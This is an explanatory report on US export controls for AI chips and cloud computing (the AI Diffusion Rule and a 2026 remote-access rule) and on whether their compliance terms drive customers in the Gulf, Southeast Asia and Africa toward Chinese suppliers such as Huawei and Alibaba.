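# Do US cloud compliance rules drive customers to Chinese cloud and AI suppliers?

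## Background: who sells cloud computing and AI chips to the rest of the world

Cloud computing companies rent out computers over a network. American companies have most of this business worldwide, and Nvidia, also American, designs most of the AI accelerators (chips built for training and running AI models) that cloud companies install. The US government regulates who may buy those chips and, increasingly, who may use them remotely. Chinese companies, mainly Huawei and Alibaba, offer alternatives in many of the countries where American companies sell.

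Do strict US terms push customers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Africa towards Chinese suppliers? Where customers do switch, is it because of the compliance burden (the cost, delay and disclosure imposed on customers who can still buy), or because of caps on quantity, refusals to sell, or doubt about what the US government will allow next year?

### Renting a computer instead of buying one

A ministry that wants a chatbot to answer questions about pensions and permits in the national language could buy its own machines or rent computing from a cloud provider. If it bought them, it would need accelerators, a building with enough power and cooling, and engineers to keep everything running, and it would pay for the chips whether or not anyone used the chatbot. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) gives the standard definition of cloud computing: on-demand access,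 over a network, to a pool of computing resources that many customers share. The provider meters each customer's use and typically charges accordingly, so the ministry's bill would rise and fall with its traffic. But the ministry would depend on terms that the provider, or the government that regulates the provider, could change.

The ministry also decides how much of the work to hand over to the provider. Under what Mell and Grance call infrastructure as a service, it rents processing power and storage and installs whatever software it likes, including its choice of AI model. With platform as a service, it builds applications using the provider's tools, and the provider manages the operating systems. With software as a service, it gets a finished chatbot, controls little beyond a few settings, and may never learn which company made the chips the chatbot runs on.

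Providers sell cloud computing from cloud regions, which are groups of data centres in one place. A customer can often choose the country, though not the machine. In November 2025, Microsoft announced plans to expand its region in Malaysia and open a new one in India, according to Advanced Television's *Global cloud infrastructure spend up 25% in Q3*. A nearby region shortens the delay before the chatbot answers. A region in the customer's own country may also be legally necessary, since some governments want citizens' data to stay there. A ministry that feels strongly about this can ask for a private cloud, which a provider runs for only one organisation, sometimes on that organisation's own premises.

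### The layers of the AI stack

An AI service rests on several layers, together called the AI stack: chips, the software that programs them, data centres and cloud services, models, and applications. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted exports of the "full AI technology stack" to allied countries, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes. The ministry has to choose a supplier at every layer, even if it makes some of the choices by default.

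How many chips a ministry needs depends on what it does with them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, as the most compute-intensive part of development. Running the trained model comes afterwards, often in many copies at once. A ministry has little reason to train a large model from scratch, and would more likely adjust an existing one with texts in its own language and run it. That takes far fewer chips than a leading AI laboratory uses, and they need not be the best on the market. Nvidia's chips are the usual choice, Google and Amazon design chips for their own clouds, and Huawei makes the Ascend line.

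Each family of chips has its own programming software, such as CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei. Code tuned for one will not run on the other without changes. A ministry has to deal with this only if it rents bare machines rather than a finished service.

The main divide at the model layer is between closed models, which the developer keeps on servers that it or a partner controls, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. OpenAI's flagship GPT models are closed, while Alibaba's Qwen family and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are largely open-weight. An open-weight model is attractive for a language with few speakers because the ministry can train it further on its own texts and keep the result. A local software firm often builds the application on top, meaning the chat window and the link to the pension records.

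Governments can restrict some of these layers more easily than others. Chips are physical objects that are easy to count, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps in their supply chain, whereas data, algorithms and trained models can be copied at almost no cost. This contrast is central to Sastry and colleagues' case for governing AI through computing power, and it largely explains why US restrictions apply mainly to hardware. A customer may therefore find one layer of the American stack hard to get while the others remain available.

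### The suppliers

Enterprises worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year before. The figures come from the market-research firm Synergy, as reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas 2026). Amazon Web Services took 26% of the total, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% and Oracle 4%. Alibaba also had 4%, roughly its level for several years, while Huawei and Tencent had about 1% each. Together, the four American companies hold close to two thirds of the world market and the three Chinese ones about 6%. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba are large enough to be called hyperscalers. Newer companies, such as CoreWeave with 2%, have grown quickly by renting out AI accelerators.

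These worldwide shares are a weak guide to who competes for a contract in Nairobi or Jakarta. They cover all cloud infrastructure, of which AI is only a part, and they include sales inside the United States and China, where customers rarely have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Three Chinese telecoms companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, also had around 1% each, and their customers are overwhelmingly in China.

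For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) searched public sources for data-centre projects in every country except the United States. They found 775, existing or planned, in 123 countries. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the US government issued the rules now in dispute, so the dataset is a useful baseline.

| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
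|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country itself | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but those projects accounted for nearly half of the money, so they were much larger on average. The Chinese figures include data centres inside China, so the figures for projects abroad would be even smaller. But Richardson and colleagues think they have undercounted Chinese operators because of a lack of public data, and they could not identify the operator of more than half the projects. The zero in the last column is therefore best read as "very little on the public record".

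In 2024, American data centre operators were common across the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East. Chinese operators were in fewer countries, concentrated in Africa (including Ghana, Zambia and Senegal) and South Asia (notably Bangladesh). Only five countries had both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. A customer who insisted on a data centre at home therefore often had only American operators to choose from, only Chinese ones, or neither.

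The remaining option is a local operator, such as a telephone company or a state-backed firm, which can build a data centre, buy Nvidia accelerators and rent them out. This appeals to the ministry politically because a local operator answers to the country's own courts, while a foreign one also answers to its home government. Richardson and colleagues point out that both the United States and China have passed laws that compel their companies to hand over data on request, wherever it is stored. Washington or Beijing can therefore still demand data from a data centre on national soil if one of their companies runs it. Local ownership solves that problem for the data, but the chips stay under US export rules whoever owns them.

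### Three ways of choosing a Chinese supplier

Because the layers come apart, a report that some country has "gone Chinese" can describe quite different purchases.

The ministry might run its chatbot on Chinese chips. Until recently that was hard to do outside China, but Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). In that case, Nvidia loses a sale and the US government loses the leverage that comes with supplying the hardware.

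A customer might instead sign with a Chinese cloud company that uses Nvidia chips, to the extent that US rules let that company obtain them. Chinese cloud companies do not necessarily offer Chinese AI chips everywhere they operate. In June 2026, Huawei Cloud already had a Latin American business with its own president, but the company was still only considering bringing its Ascend chips to the region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). When a customer chooses a Chinese cloud that runs on Nvidia chips, an American cloud company loses the customer and a Chinese operator gains custody of the data, but Nvidia may lose nothing.

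Or the ministry might download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on machines it rents from Amazon or Microsoft. American cloud companies compete partly on how many models they offer. Advanced Television reported that Microsoft's platform for AI developers had more than 11,000 by late 2025. In this case, American companies keep the revenue from both cloud and chips. The Chinese developer gains a user and some influence over what the chatbot will and will not say, but may well earn nothing.

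A customer can also buy the whole stack from one Chinese company. In September 2026, Huawei promoted computing clusters, a platform of hosted models and a platform for building AI agents together, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Cloud Rolls Out Enterprise AI Products Across the Board* (2026). Huawei said over 100 enterprises were already using the agent platform. Strict US terms may well affect Chinese suppliers differently for each of these purchases, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the rest.

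### Export controls, and why they follow the chip

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on commercial items that also have military uses, including advanced AI accelerators. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, who will use it and for what. Many items need none. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, including Huawei, that face additional licence requirements. BIS usually imposes a ban by requiring a licence and announcing a presumption that it will deny applications, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains.

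These rules apply to the item itself, so they still apply after the first sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* describes them as covering "all U.S. origin items wherever located". If a data-centre company in Malaysia sells some of its Nvidia accelerators to a buyer in another country, the sale is a reexport, which the bureau's *What is a reexport?* defines as a shipment from one foreign country to another. It may need a US licence even if no American takes part. The regulations also cover a sale to another company in Malaysia, which counts as a transfer within the country. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine and the loss of its right to receive US exports, which is the more serious penalty for a business that depends on Nvidia chips.

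Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but American law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, or in plants that depend on it. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS widened the rule in 2020 to cover any chipmaker using American technology to produce chips for Huawei. CSIS describes how the rule also covers memory chips that Samsung and SK Hynix make with American equipment.

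US export controls are designed around shipments, so they are hard to apply to rented computing. When a company in Shanghai rents Nvidia accelerators in a Malaysian data centre, no chip crosses a border. Washington has tried both to limit where the chips go and to license their remote use. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took the first approach, but BIS stopped enforcing it that May and rescinded it in November 2026. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 takes the second, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises it.

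## What the US rules require of cloud providers and their customers

Debates about these rules often refer to the "burden" on foreign customers without specifying whether they mean compliance work, a cap, a refusal or uncertainty. If a Malaysian company wants to fill a data centre with Nvidia accelerators and rent them out, BIS may ask for documents showing who owns the company, who its customers are and how it guards the building. This is compliance work, and a company that does it gets its chips. Under a cap, a company can't buy more chips once it or its country has used up its allowance, however good its paperwork is. Under a refusal, it can't buy any. Uncertainty affects a company that can buy freely today but has to borrow money for a data centre without knowing what BIS will allow when the chips need replacing.

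The review policy attached to a licence requirement matters at least as much as the requirement itself. If BIS approves nearly every application, the requirement is mostly paperwork. If BIS presumes denial, the requirement amounts to a refusal. If BIS decides case by case, applicants may not know for months whether they will get a licence.

### Checking who the customer is

For most of the cloud industry's history, US export controls barely applied to rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it took the same view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). American providers also had no duty to find out who their customers were. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer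 Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a practice borrowed from banking, in which providers would verify the identity of customers who used very large amounts of computing, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile.

Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on Chinese use of American clouds. A provider can see how much computing each customer uses and can switch it off, whereas the US government cannot recall an exported chip. They also feared that under a ban American cloud companies would lose market share while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere. This early argument is similar to the substitution argument, but it concerns Chinese customers rather than those in third countries.

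In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. American providers of infrastructure as a service, and foreign companies that resell their services, would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep records such as addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was almost entirely paperwork and set no cap, although the department could have restricted or barred accounts for particular people or jurisdictions.

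The proposal rested on two executive orders, one that President Trump signed in January 2021 and one that President Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The proposal would have applied to American clouds and their resellers but not to Alibaba or Huawei, so it fits the complaint that compliance rules handicap American clouds better than any other measure discussed here, although it has never taken effect.

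### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS relied mainly on caps stated in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 accelerator that has become the usual unit of comparison, performs a little under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

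Before its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security required licences to export advanced chips only to certain destinations, which from October 2023 included the Gulf states, and to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The framework extended the requirement to the whole world and then relaxed it to different degrees. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the result as three tiers.

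Tier one was the United States and 18 allies and partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not, without permission, pass the chips on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. Tier three was China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, for which BIS would continue to presume that licence applications should be denied. All other countries were in tier two, including the Gulf monarchies, most of Southeast Asia, most of Africa, India and, as Carnegie points out, almost two dozen members of NATO.

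A tier-two buyer could order up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. It had to certify that the order would not take it over the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days. A ministry running a pensions chatbot would easily have stayed under that limit. A more likely difficulty was that the licence exception did not cover sales through distributors, so an organisation that usually bought its servers from a local reseller would have had to deal directly with an exporter.

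A larger buyer needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for that country reached 790,000,000 TPP, about 50,000 H100s, in total from 2025 to 2027. After that it would deny applications. A government could get its country's cap raised by up to 100% if it satisfied Washington that it would protect the chips.

Every application under the cap had to include a firm purchase order, but a company could not reserve part of the quota while it negotiated one. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* predicted that companies would apply early with orders they might later change, which would make BIS's running totals less accurate. It was unclear how BIS would divide the last of a quota between companies that applied at the same time.

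A data-centre company in tier two could avoid the national cap by becoming a national validated end user, which gave it a separate allowance in each country where it held that status. The allowance started at 633,000,000 TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose to 5,064,000,000 (about 320,000) in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep such companies roughly a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

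By the last quarter of 2026, a single validated company could have had more than five times the national cap. In return, it had to go through what BIS called "an intensive application process", accept security conditions, and disclose its dealings with Chinese government and military bodies. CSIS advised companies to consider whether they were willing to show trade secrets to the US government and how much their business in China was worth. A company with large Chinese customers might well have decided not to apply.

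American cloud companies had an easier route. A company headquartered in tier one could apply to become a universal validated end user, and that one authorisation let it build data centres almost anywhere outside tier three. It had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power in countries outside tier one, and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

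These limits were looser than they may look. An American hyperscaler that owned the equivalent of a million H100s, for example, could have placed 250,000 of them outside tier one, including 70,000 (7% of its total) in Malaysia. All the unvalidated buyers in Malaysia would have shared a cap of 50,000. The hyperscaler's chips would presumably not have counted against that cap, because BIS planned to count only licensed chips.

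The rule required little of customers who only rented computing. BIS wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on access to advanced models through applications and programming interfaces. A bank in Jakarta, for example, could keep using an American model hosted in Virginia or Singapore without filing anything. The rule could still affect the bank indirectly by limiting how much computing capacity anyone could install nearby.

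### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May it announced that it would rescind the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime, and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The national caps therefore never limited any tier-two buyer. Any customer that turned to a Chinese supplier in early 2025 because of the rule was responding to an expected shortage rather than an actual one.

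The announcement removed the prospect of caps, but the rule stayed in the regulations. Some of its provisions had codified earlier guidance, and Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity, lasting until November 2026, about which of these still applied. Older requirements remained in force, so buyers in the Gulf still needed licences and negotiated their terms deal by deal.

President Trump also signed an executive order in July 2025 directing the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program to promote American AI abroad. Groups of companies propose packages that cover the whole AI stack, and they name the countries they want to sell to. Packages the government selects can receive federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic support.

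The programme can make an American offer cheaper, which may matter a lot against a Chinese competitor with state financing. It does not replace a licence, because the order requires every package to comply with export controls. Any cap or licence refusal would still apply to the buyer.

In January 2026, meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on chip sales to China. It moved to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, provided that the seller met certain conditions. Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips outside China took longer. Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that Washington was still considering them at the end of August, and that cloud providers and data-centre operators in Southeast Asia were the most likely to face extra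 compliance work. The Commerce Department was still finalising the rule shortly before its release, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*.

A Malaysian operator that ordered chips in the summer of 2025 therefore faced no cap, but it could not know which customers it would be allowed to serve once the chips were running. This uncertainty created no expense that the operator could record in its accounts, but a lender might reasonably have charged it more for the risk.

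### The 2026 remote-access rule

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that Commerce issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comment. BIS did not write the rule, and its announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

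The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two new licence requirements affecting cloud computing. Under one, which applies worldwide, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The requirement also covers computing provided to those companies' subsidiaries, such as a Singapore company with a Chinese parent.

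The volume becomes significant above 12,000,000 TPP. That is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, less than half of what any tier-two buyer could have bought each year under the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. Nvidia's newer systems come as racks of 72 accelerators. By Nvidia's published performance figures, a GB300 rack has a TPP of about 4.3 million (72 chips at 60,000 each), so it takes three racks to exceed the threshold. With the next generation, Vera Rubin, it takes one or two, depending on which of Nvidia's figures one uses.

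The threshold is far below the scale of frontier training. The Diffusion Rule's smallest allowance for a national validated end user was 40,000 H100s, more than fifty times the threshold, and BIS considered even that a generation behind. The threshold is low partly because BIS now wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. It also measures capacity rather than use, so a Chinese company that rents four racks for two weeks counts the same as one that rents them for three years. Egan and Heim had suggested a threshold in total operations, which a provider can calculate from the chip-hours it bills.

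The rule adds up the computing in "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay under the threshold just by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains the term as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Cloud regions normally work this way, so the firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

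The requirement also continues to apply after delivery. If a data centre serves local customers at first and later signs a large Chinese one, its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 (90 days from 19 November) to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network, are exempt. That exemption could cover much of what Chinese internet companies run abroad.

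BIS reviews these applications case by case, so an operator with Chinese customers faces paperwork, uncertainty and possible refusal. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule includes contestable assertions about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so an operator may also be unsure about contracts it thought were lawful when it signed them.

The other new requirement is a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or a lower standing under US export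 controls.

Rescinding the Diffusion Rule restored the older requirements for the Gulf states and certain other countries, and removed the worldwide requirement. It also abolished several of the 2025 exceptions. Morrison Foerster mention only the chip-manufacturing exception as surviving, which suggests that the small-order exception is gone. If so, a Malaysian university that wants a hundred H100s now needs a licence, whereas under the Diffusion Rule it would have needed only a certificate.

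BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may then revise the text. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be among the main subjects. The comment period ends four weeks before the deadline for existing services, so an operator with large Chinese customers will probably have to apply, or drop those customers, before it learns whether BIS intends to change either provision.

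### Who bears each burden

The effects of the two rules vary considerably from buyer to buyer. The following cases assume that the buyer wants advanced Nvidia accelerators and has no Chinese parent company.

| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule, had BIS enforced it | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company building in Malaysia | One authorisation for most of the world, with limits on the share of its computing placed abroad | No licence, if the exporter files reports |
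| Malaysian operator with local customers | Certificate for small orders; beyond that, a licence under the national cap, or validated status | Licence |
| Malaysian operator renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies | Same routes, but validated status much harder to get | Licence, with case-by-case review of the Chinese use |
| Emirati operator with local customers | Same as the Malaysian operator with local customers | Licence, as since 2023 |
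| Kenyan operator with local customers | Same as the Malaysian operator with local customers | No licence |
| Ministry renting from a cloud provider | Nothing to file | Nothing to file, though the provider must check its customers' ownership |

For Kenya and most of Africa, the rule now in force is much lighter than its predecessor. A Kenyan operator can buy as many chips as it can afford if it keeps its Chinese business below the threshold. Most African customers need no licence and face no cap, so it is unclear how the November rule would drive them to Huawei. The Malaysian operator has a stronger grievance, because it must apply for a licence to serve Malaysian hospitals while an American competitor in Malaysia does not.

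Both rules therefore favour large American cloud companies over local operators. The Diffusion Rule was meant to do this. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US officials wanted American cloud providers, and any local companies that earned validated status, to control access to AI computing in countries the officials did not fully trust. A customer in Kuala Lumpur whose local provider cannot get accelerators may go to Huawei, but it may also go to Microsoft, which can get them. If it chooses Microsoft, the restriction has moved business from a Malaysian company to an American one.

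That complicates but does not refute the claim that strict terms hurt American clouds. Oracle lobbied against the Diffusion Rule as fiercely as Nvidia did, and it had reason to, since the rule's limits on placing computing abroad would have constrained any American company whose growth was mainly foreign. The exclusion in the 2026 rule is also narrow. BIS wrote it for the five added countries, and it exempts American companies from the requirement that depends on the destination but not from the one that depends on Chinese use. An American cloud that wants to rent four GB300 racks in Singapore to a Chinese company therefore faces the same Chinese-use requirement as its local rival.

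Nvidia's interests differ from those of the cloud companies. It loses a sale whenever a local operator cannot get a licence, unless an American cloud company buys the chips instead. When Nvidia warns that a rule will hand markets to Huawei, it may be right about accelerators even if Amazon and Microsoft gain customers.

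## The argument that strict terms help Chinese suppliers, premise by premise

### The critics of the AI Diffusion Rule

Oracle attacked the rule before BIS had published it. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, argued in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024) that countries denied American chips would buy Chinese ones, and that weaker chips would do because a customer could use more of them. He suggested calling the rule the "Export Control Framework for the Advancement of Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, and SMIC" (SMIC is China's largest chip manufacturer). In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), he wrote that the rule would shrink the world chip market for American firms by 80% and "hand it to the Chinese", without showing how he arrived at the figure. A month later, in *America Last?* (2025), he predicted that customers would turn to Chinese clouds running models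 like DeepSeek's.

Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7% limit on computing in any one tier-two country, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by Barath Harithas.

Microsoft complained mainly about uncertainty. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, a February 2025 blog post, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that customers in tier-two countries no longer trusted that they could buy enough computing capacity in future. He called the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". He also wrote that Beijing was using the rule to argue that countries could not rely on the United States (Semafor, 2025). Microsoft was spending $80 billion that year on AI infrastructure, a large part of it abroad. Smith wanted BIS to drop the caps but keep the security standards, which Microsoft could meet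 more easily than most of its smaller competitors.

Nvidia's January 2025 statement was vaguer. The company warned that the rule would "weaken America's global competitiveness" but named no Chinese competitor. Nvidia sold more chips abroad than in the United States, and 17% of its revenue came from China, according to Fortune (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, was more explicit, saying the caps would push foreign customers to alternatives "even if those alternatives are less advanced and secure". The CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications companies, said the rule might encourage competitors "to fill the gap".

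Two think tanks that do not sell chips reached similar conclusions. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that countries short of American chips would build supply chains outside US jurisdiction and form closer technological ties with China. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Strategy*, co-sponsored by the Boston Global Forum, predicted that Chinese cloud companies would offer these countries subsidised packages. Like Microsoft, it favoured keeping the licensing system and removing the caps.

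The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule for stifling innovation, imposing burdensome requirements and damaging diplomatic relations, but did not claim that it would drive customers to China. The administration also had a political motive for condemning its predecessor's work. On the same day, the bureau issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, which gave foreign buyers a legal reason to hesitate about choosing them.

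### The defenders

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department wrote the rule, said it would "help build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world" without stifling innovation, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*.

The main corporate defence was Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that Chinese chips were a poor substitute. By its figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and it thought Chinese software could take years to catch up. It also worried that AI data centres would move overseas, as chip factories had; the American share of world semiconductor production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%. Anthropic buys computing rather than selling chips, so it would not have lost export sales,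 and it competes with Chinese developers. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* notes that Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic. Amazon might have won customers from restricted local operators.

Some defenders thought the rule would draw customers away from China. To become a national validated end user, a company had to show that it was cutting its dependence on Chinese suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation saw this as an incentive for tier-two companies to leave the Chinese ecosystem, though it warned that the American advantage would not last. Harithas expected the economics of data centres to help, because an operator with a new building, large loans and no chips would probably lease the space to an American cloud company that could fill it immediately. He also said that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term.

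The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, argued in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025) that the rule was too rigid for allies but would likely have made real progress in keeping advanced technology from China. It proposed selling freely to customers that adopted strict economic security measures, such as screening foreign investment.

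The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) made a more detailed case for repairing the tiers, mainly to limit smuggling. After Washington imposed controls on the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and Carnegie expected it to move again if BIS added countries one at a time. (BIS did so in November 2026.) Carnegie also doubted that US officials could handle the alternative of dozens of bilateral negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions.

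Carnegie would have put the whole European Union, Israel and Switzerland in the top tier, raised India's cap, and exempted trusted American cloud companies from the 7% limit. But it would have tightened the exception for small orders from about 1,700 H100s a year to about 300, with that limit doubling annually for three years. It feared that buyers could use shell companies to combine many small orders into a large one. Carnegie acknowledged the critics' worry, describing China as a "latent but real source of competition" that could grow if restrictions became excessive. So its dispute with Microsoft was largely about how strict the rules could be before that happened.

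### Five premises

The critics rarely spelled out the steps between a US restriction and a Chinese sale. The substitution argument needs all of the following:

1. The terms bind some customers, who would otherwise have bought more American computing, or bought it sooner.
2. Those customers would rather leave than accept the terms.
3. A Chinese supplier can serve them.
4. They choose it over a local operator, a supplier from another country, or waiting.
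5. The terms, rather than price or politics, cause the switch.

The argument assumes that the terms would have constrained some customers. Carnegie points out that most data centres have far fewer than 50,000 H100s, and that research and small commercial projects typically need fewer than 1,700. Harithas replies that the limits allow fewer chips with each generation, since 50,000 H100s have the same total processing performance (TPP) as about 13,200 GB300s. But those 13,200 chips can do roughly the same work, so the cap gets tighter only if customers need more computing.

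Harithas cites projections that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was due to lease 628 megawatts, nearly a fifth of the total. A cap that kept Nvidia chips from ByteDance would probably have done what BIS intended without driving any Malaysian customer to a Chinese supplier.

The choice between accepting the terms and leaving matters mainly when the terms impose a compliance burden, because accepting them does not exempt a customer from a cap or overturn a refusal. A customer faced with paperwork will leave only if complying costs more than moving data, software and staff to another supplier. Harithas expected moving to become prohibitively expensive over time.

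Several critics seem to have agreed that paperwork was not the main problem. Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards and the Wilson Center wanted to keep licensing, so they probably didn't think either was driving customers to Huawei. The Semiconductor Industry Association blamed both the caps and the compliance burden. Oracle objected most strongly to the burden. Glueck complained at length that validated cloud companies would have to meet FedRAMP High, a US government security standard, in all their data centres worldwide. By his count, none of the data centres outside the United States met it. Oracle would have done this work itself, though its customers might have noticed higher prices or fewer locations.

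Uncertainty could lead even a customer that accepts today's terms to hedge. A bank that can get all the computing it needs this year may still want a second supplier if it suspects Washington will introduce a cap next year. Smith's point about confidence is therefore stronger than the complaints about paperwork, though he offered no examples of customers who left.

Chinese capacity was the weakest point in the argument in 2025. In June, a month after BIS dropped the rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that "most or all" would go to companies in China, TahawulTech reported. Using more chips to make up for weaker ones, as Glueck suggests, doesn't work if Huawei has no more to sell. It might work later, especially in the Gulf, where cheap energy makes inefficient chips more tolerable. Kessler also warned against "a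 false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

The Semiconductor Industry Association asked the government to check, before restricting American products, whether foreign products of comparable quality were available in sufficient quantities. That check would also have been a good test of the association's own prediction. The association cited two newspaper reports to show that foreign cloud companies were expanding, one about Alibaba's AI models and one about Huawei's Arabic model and new data centre in Egypt. Neither report includes the number of AI accelerators a foreign customer could have bought.

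Even where a Chinese supplier has chips, a customer has other options, including the American cloud companies. Harithas expected those companies to take much of the restricted business, and expected Australia to attract projects displaced from Malaysia. Glueck was probably right that major economies would not "sit out the AI revolution", but they could have joined it without Huawei. Brookings named India, Brazil, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as countries that could invest in new sources of computing. Harithas imagined a group of countries building a "Third Way", an AI stack good enough for most uses and independent of both superpowers. Such a project might take a lot of business from Nvidia without much of it going to Huawei.

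The hardest premise to establish is that the terms caused customers to switch. Huawei's expansion in Egypt, one of the association's two examples, was reported in May 2024, eight months before the rule. Several critics also compared AI with telecoms, where Huawei won much of the world market. But Glueck attributed that success to subsidised prices, and the Wilson Center attributed it partly to the lack of an equivalent American supplier. Neither explanation involves strict terms on American exports. The comparison shows that Huawei can win customers on price, and it might do so whatever BIS decides.

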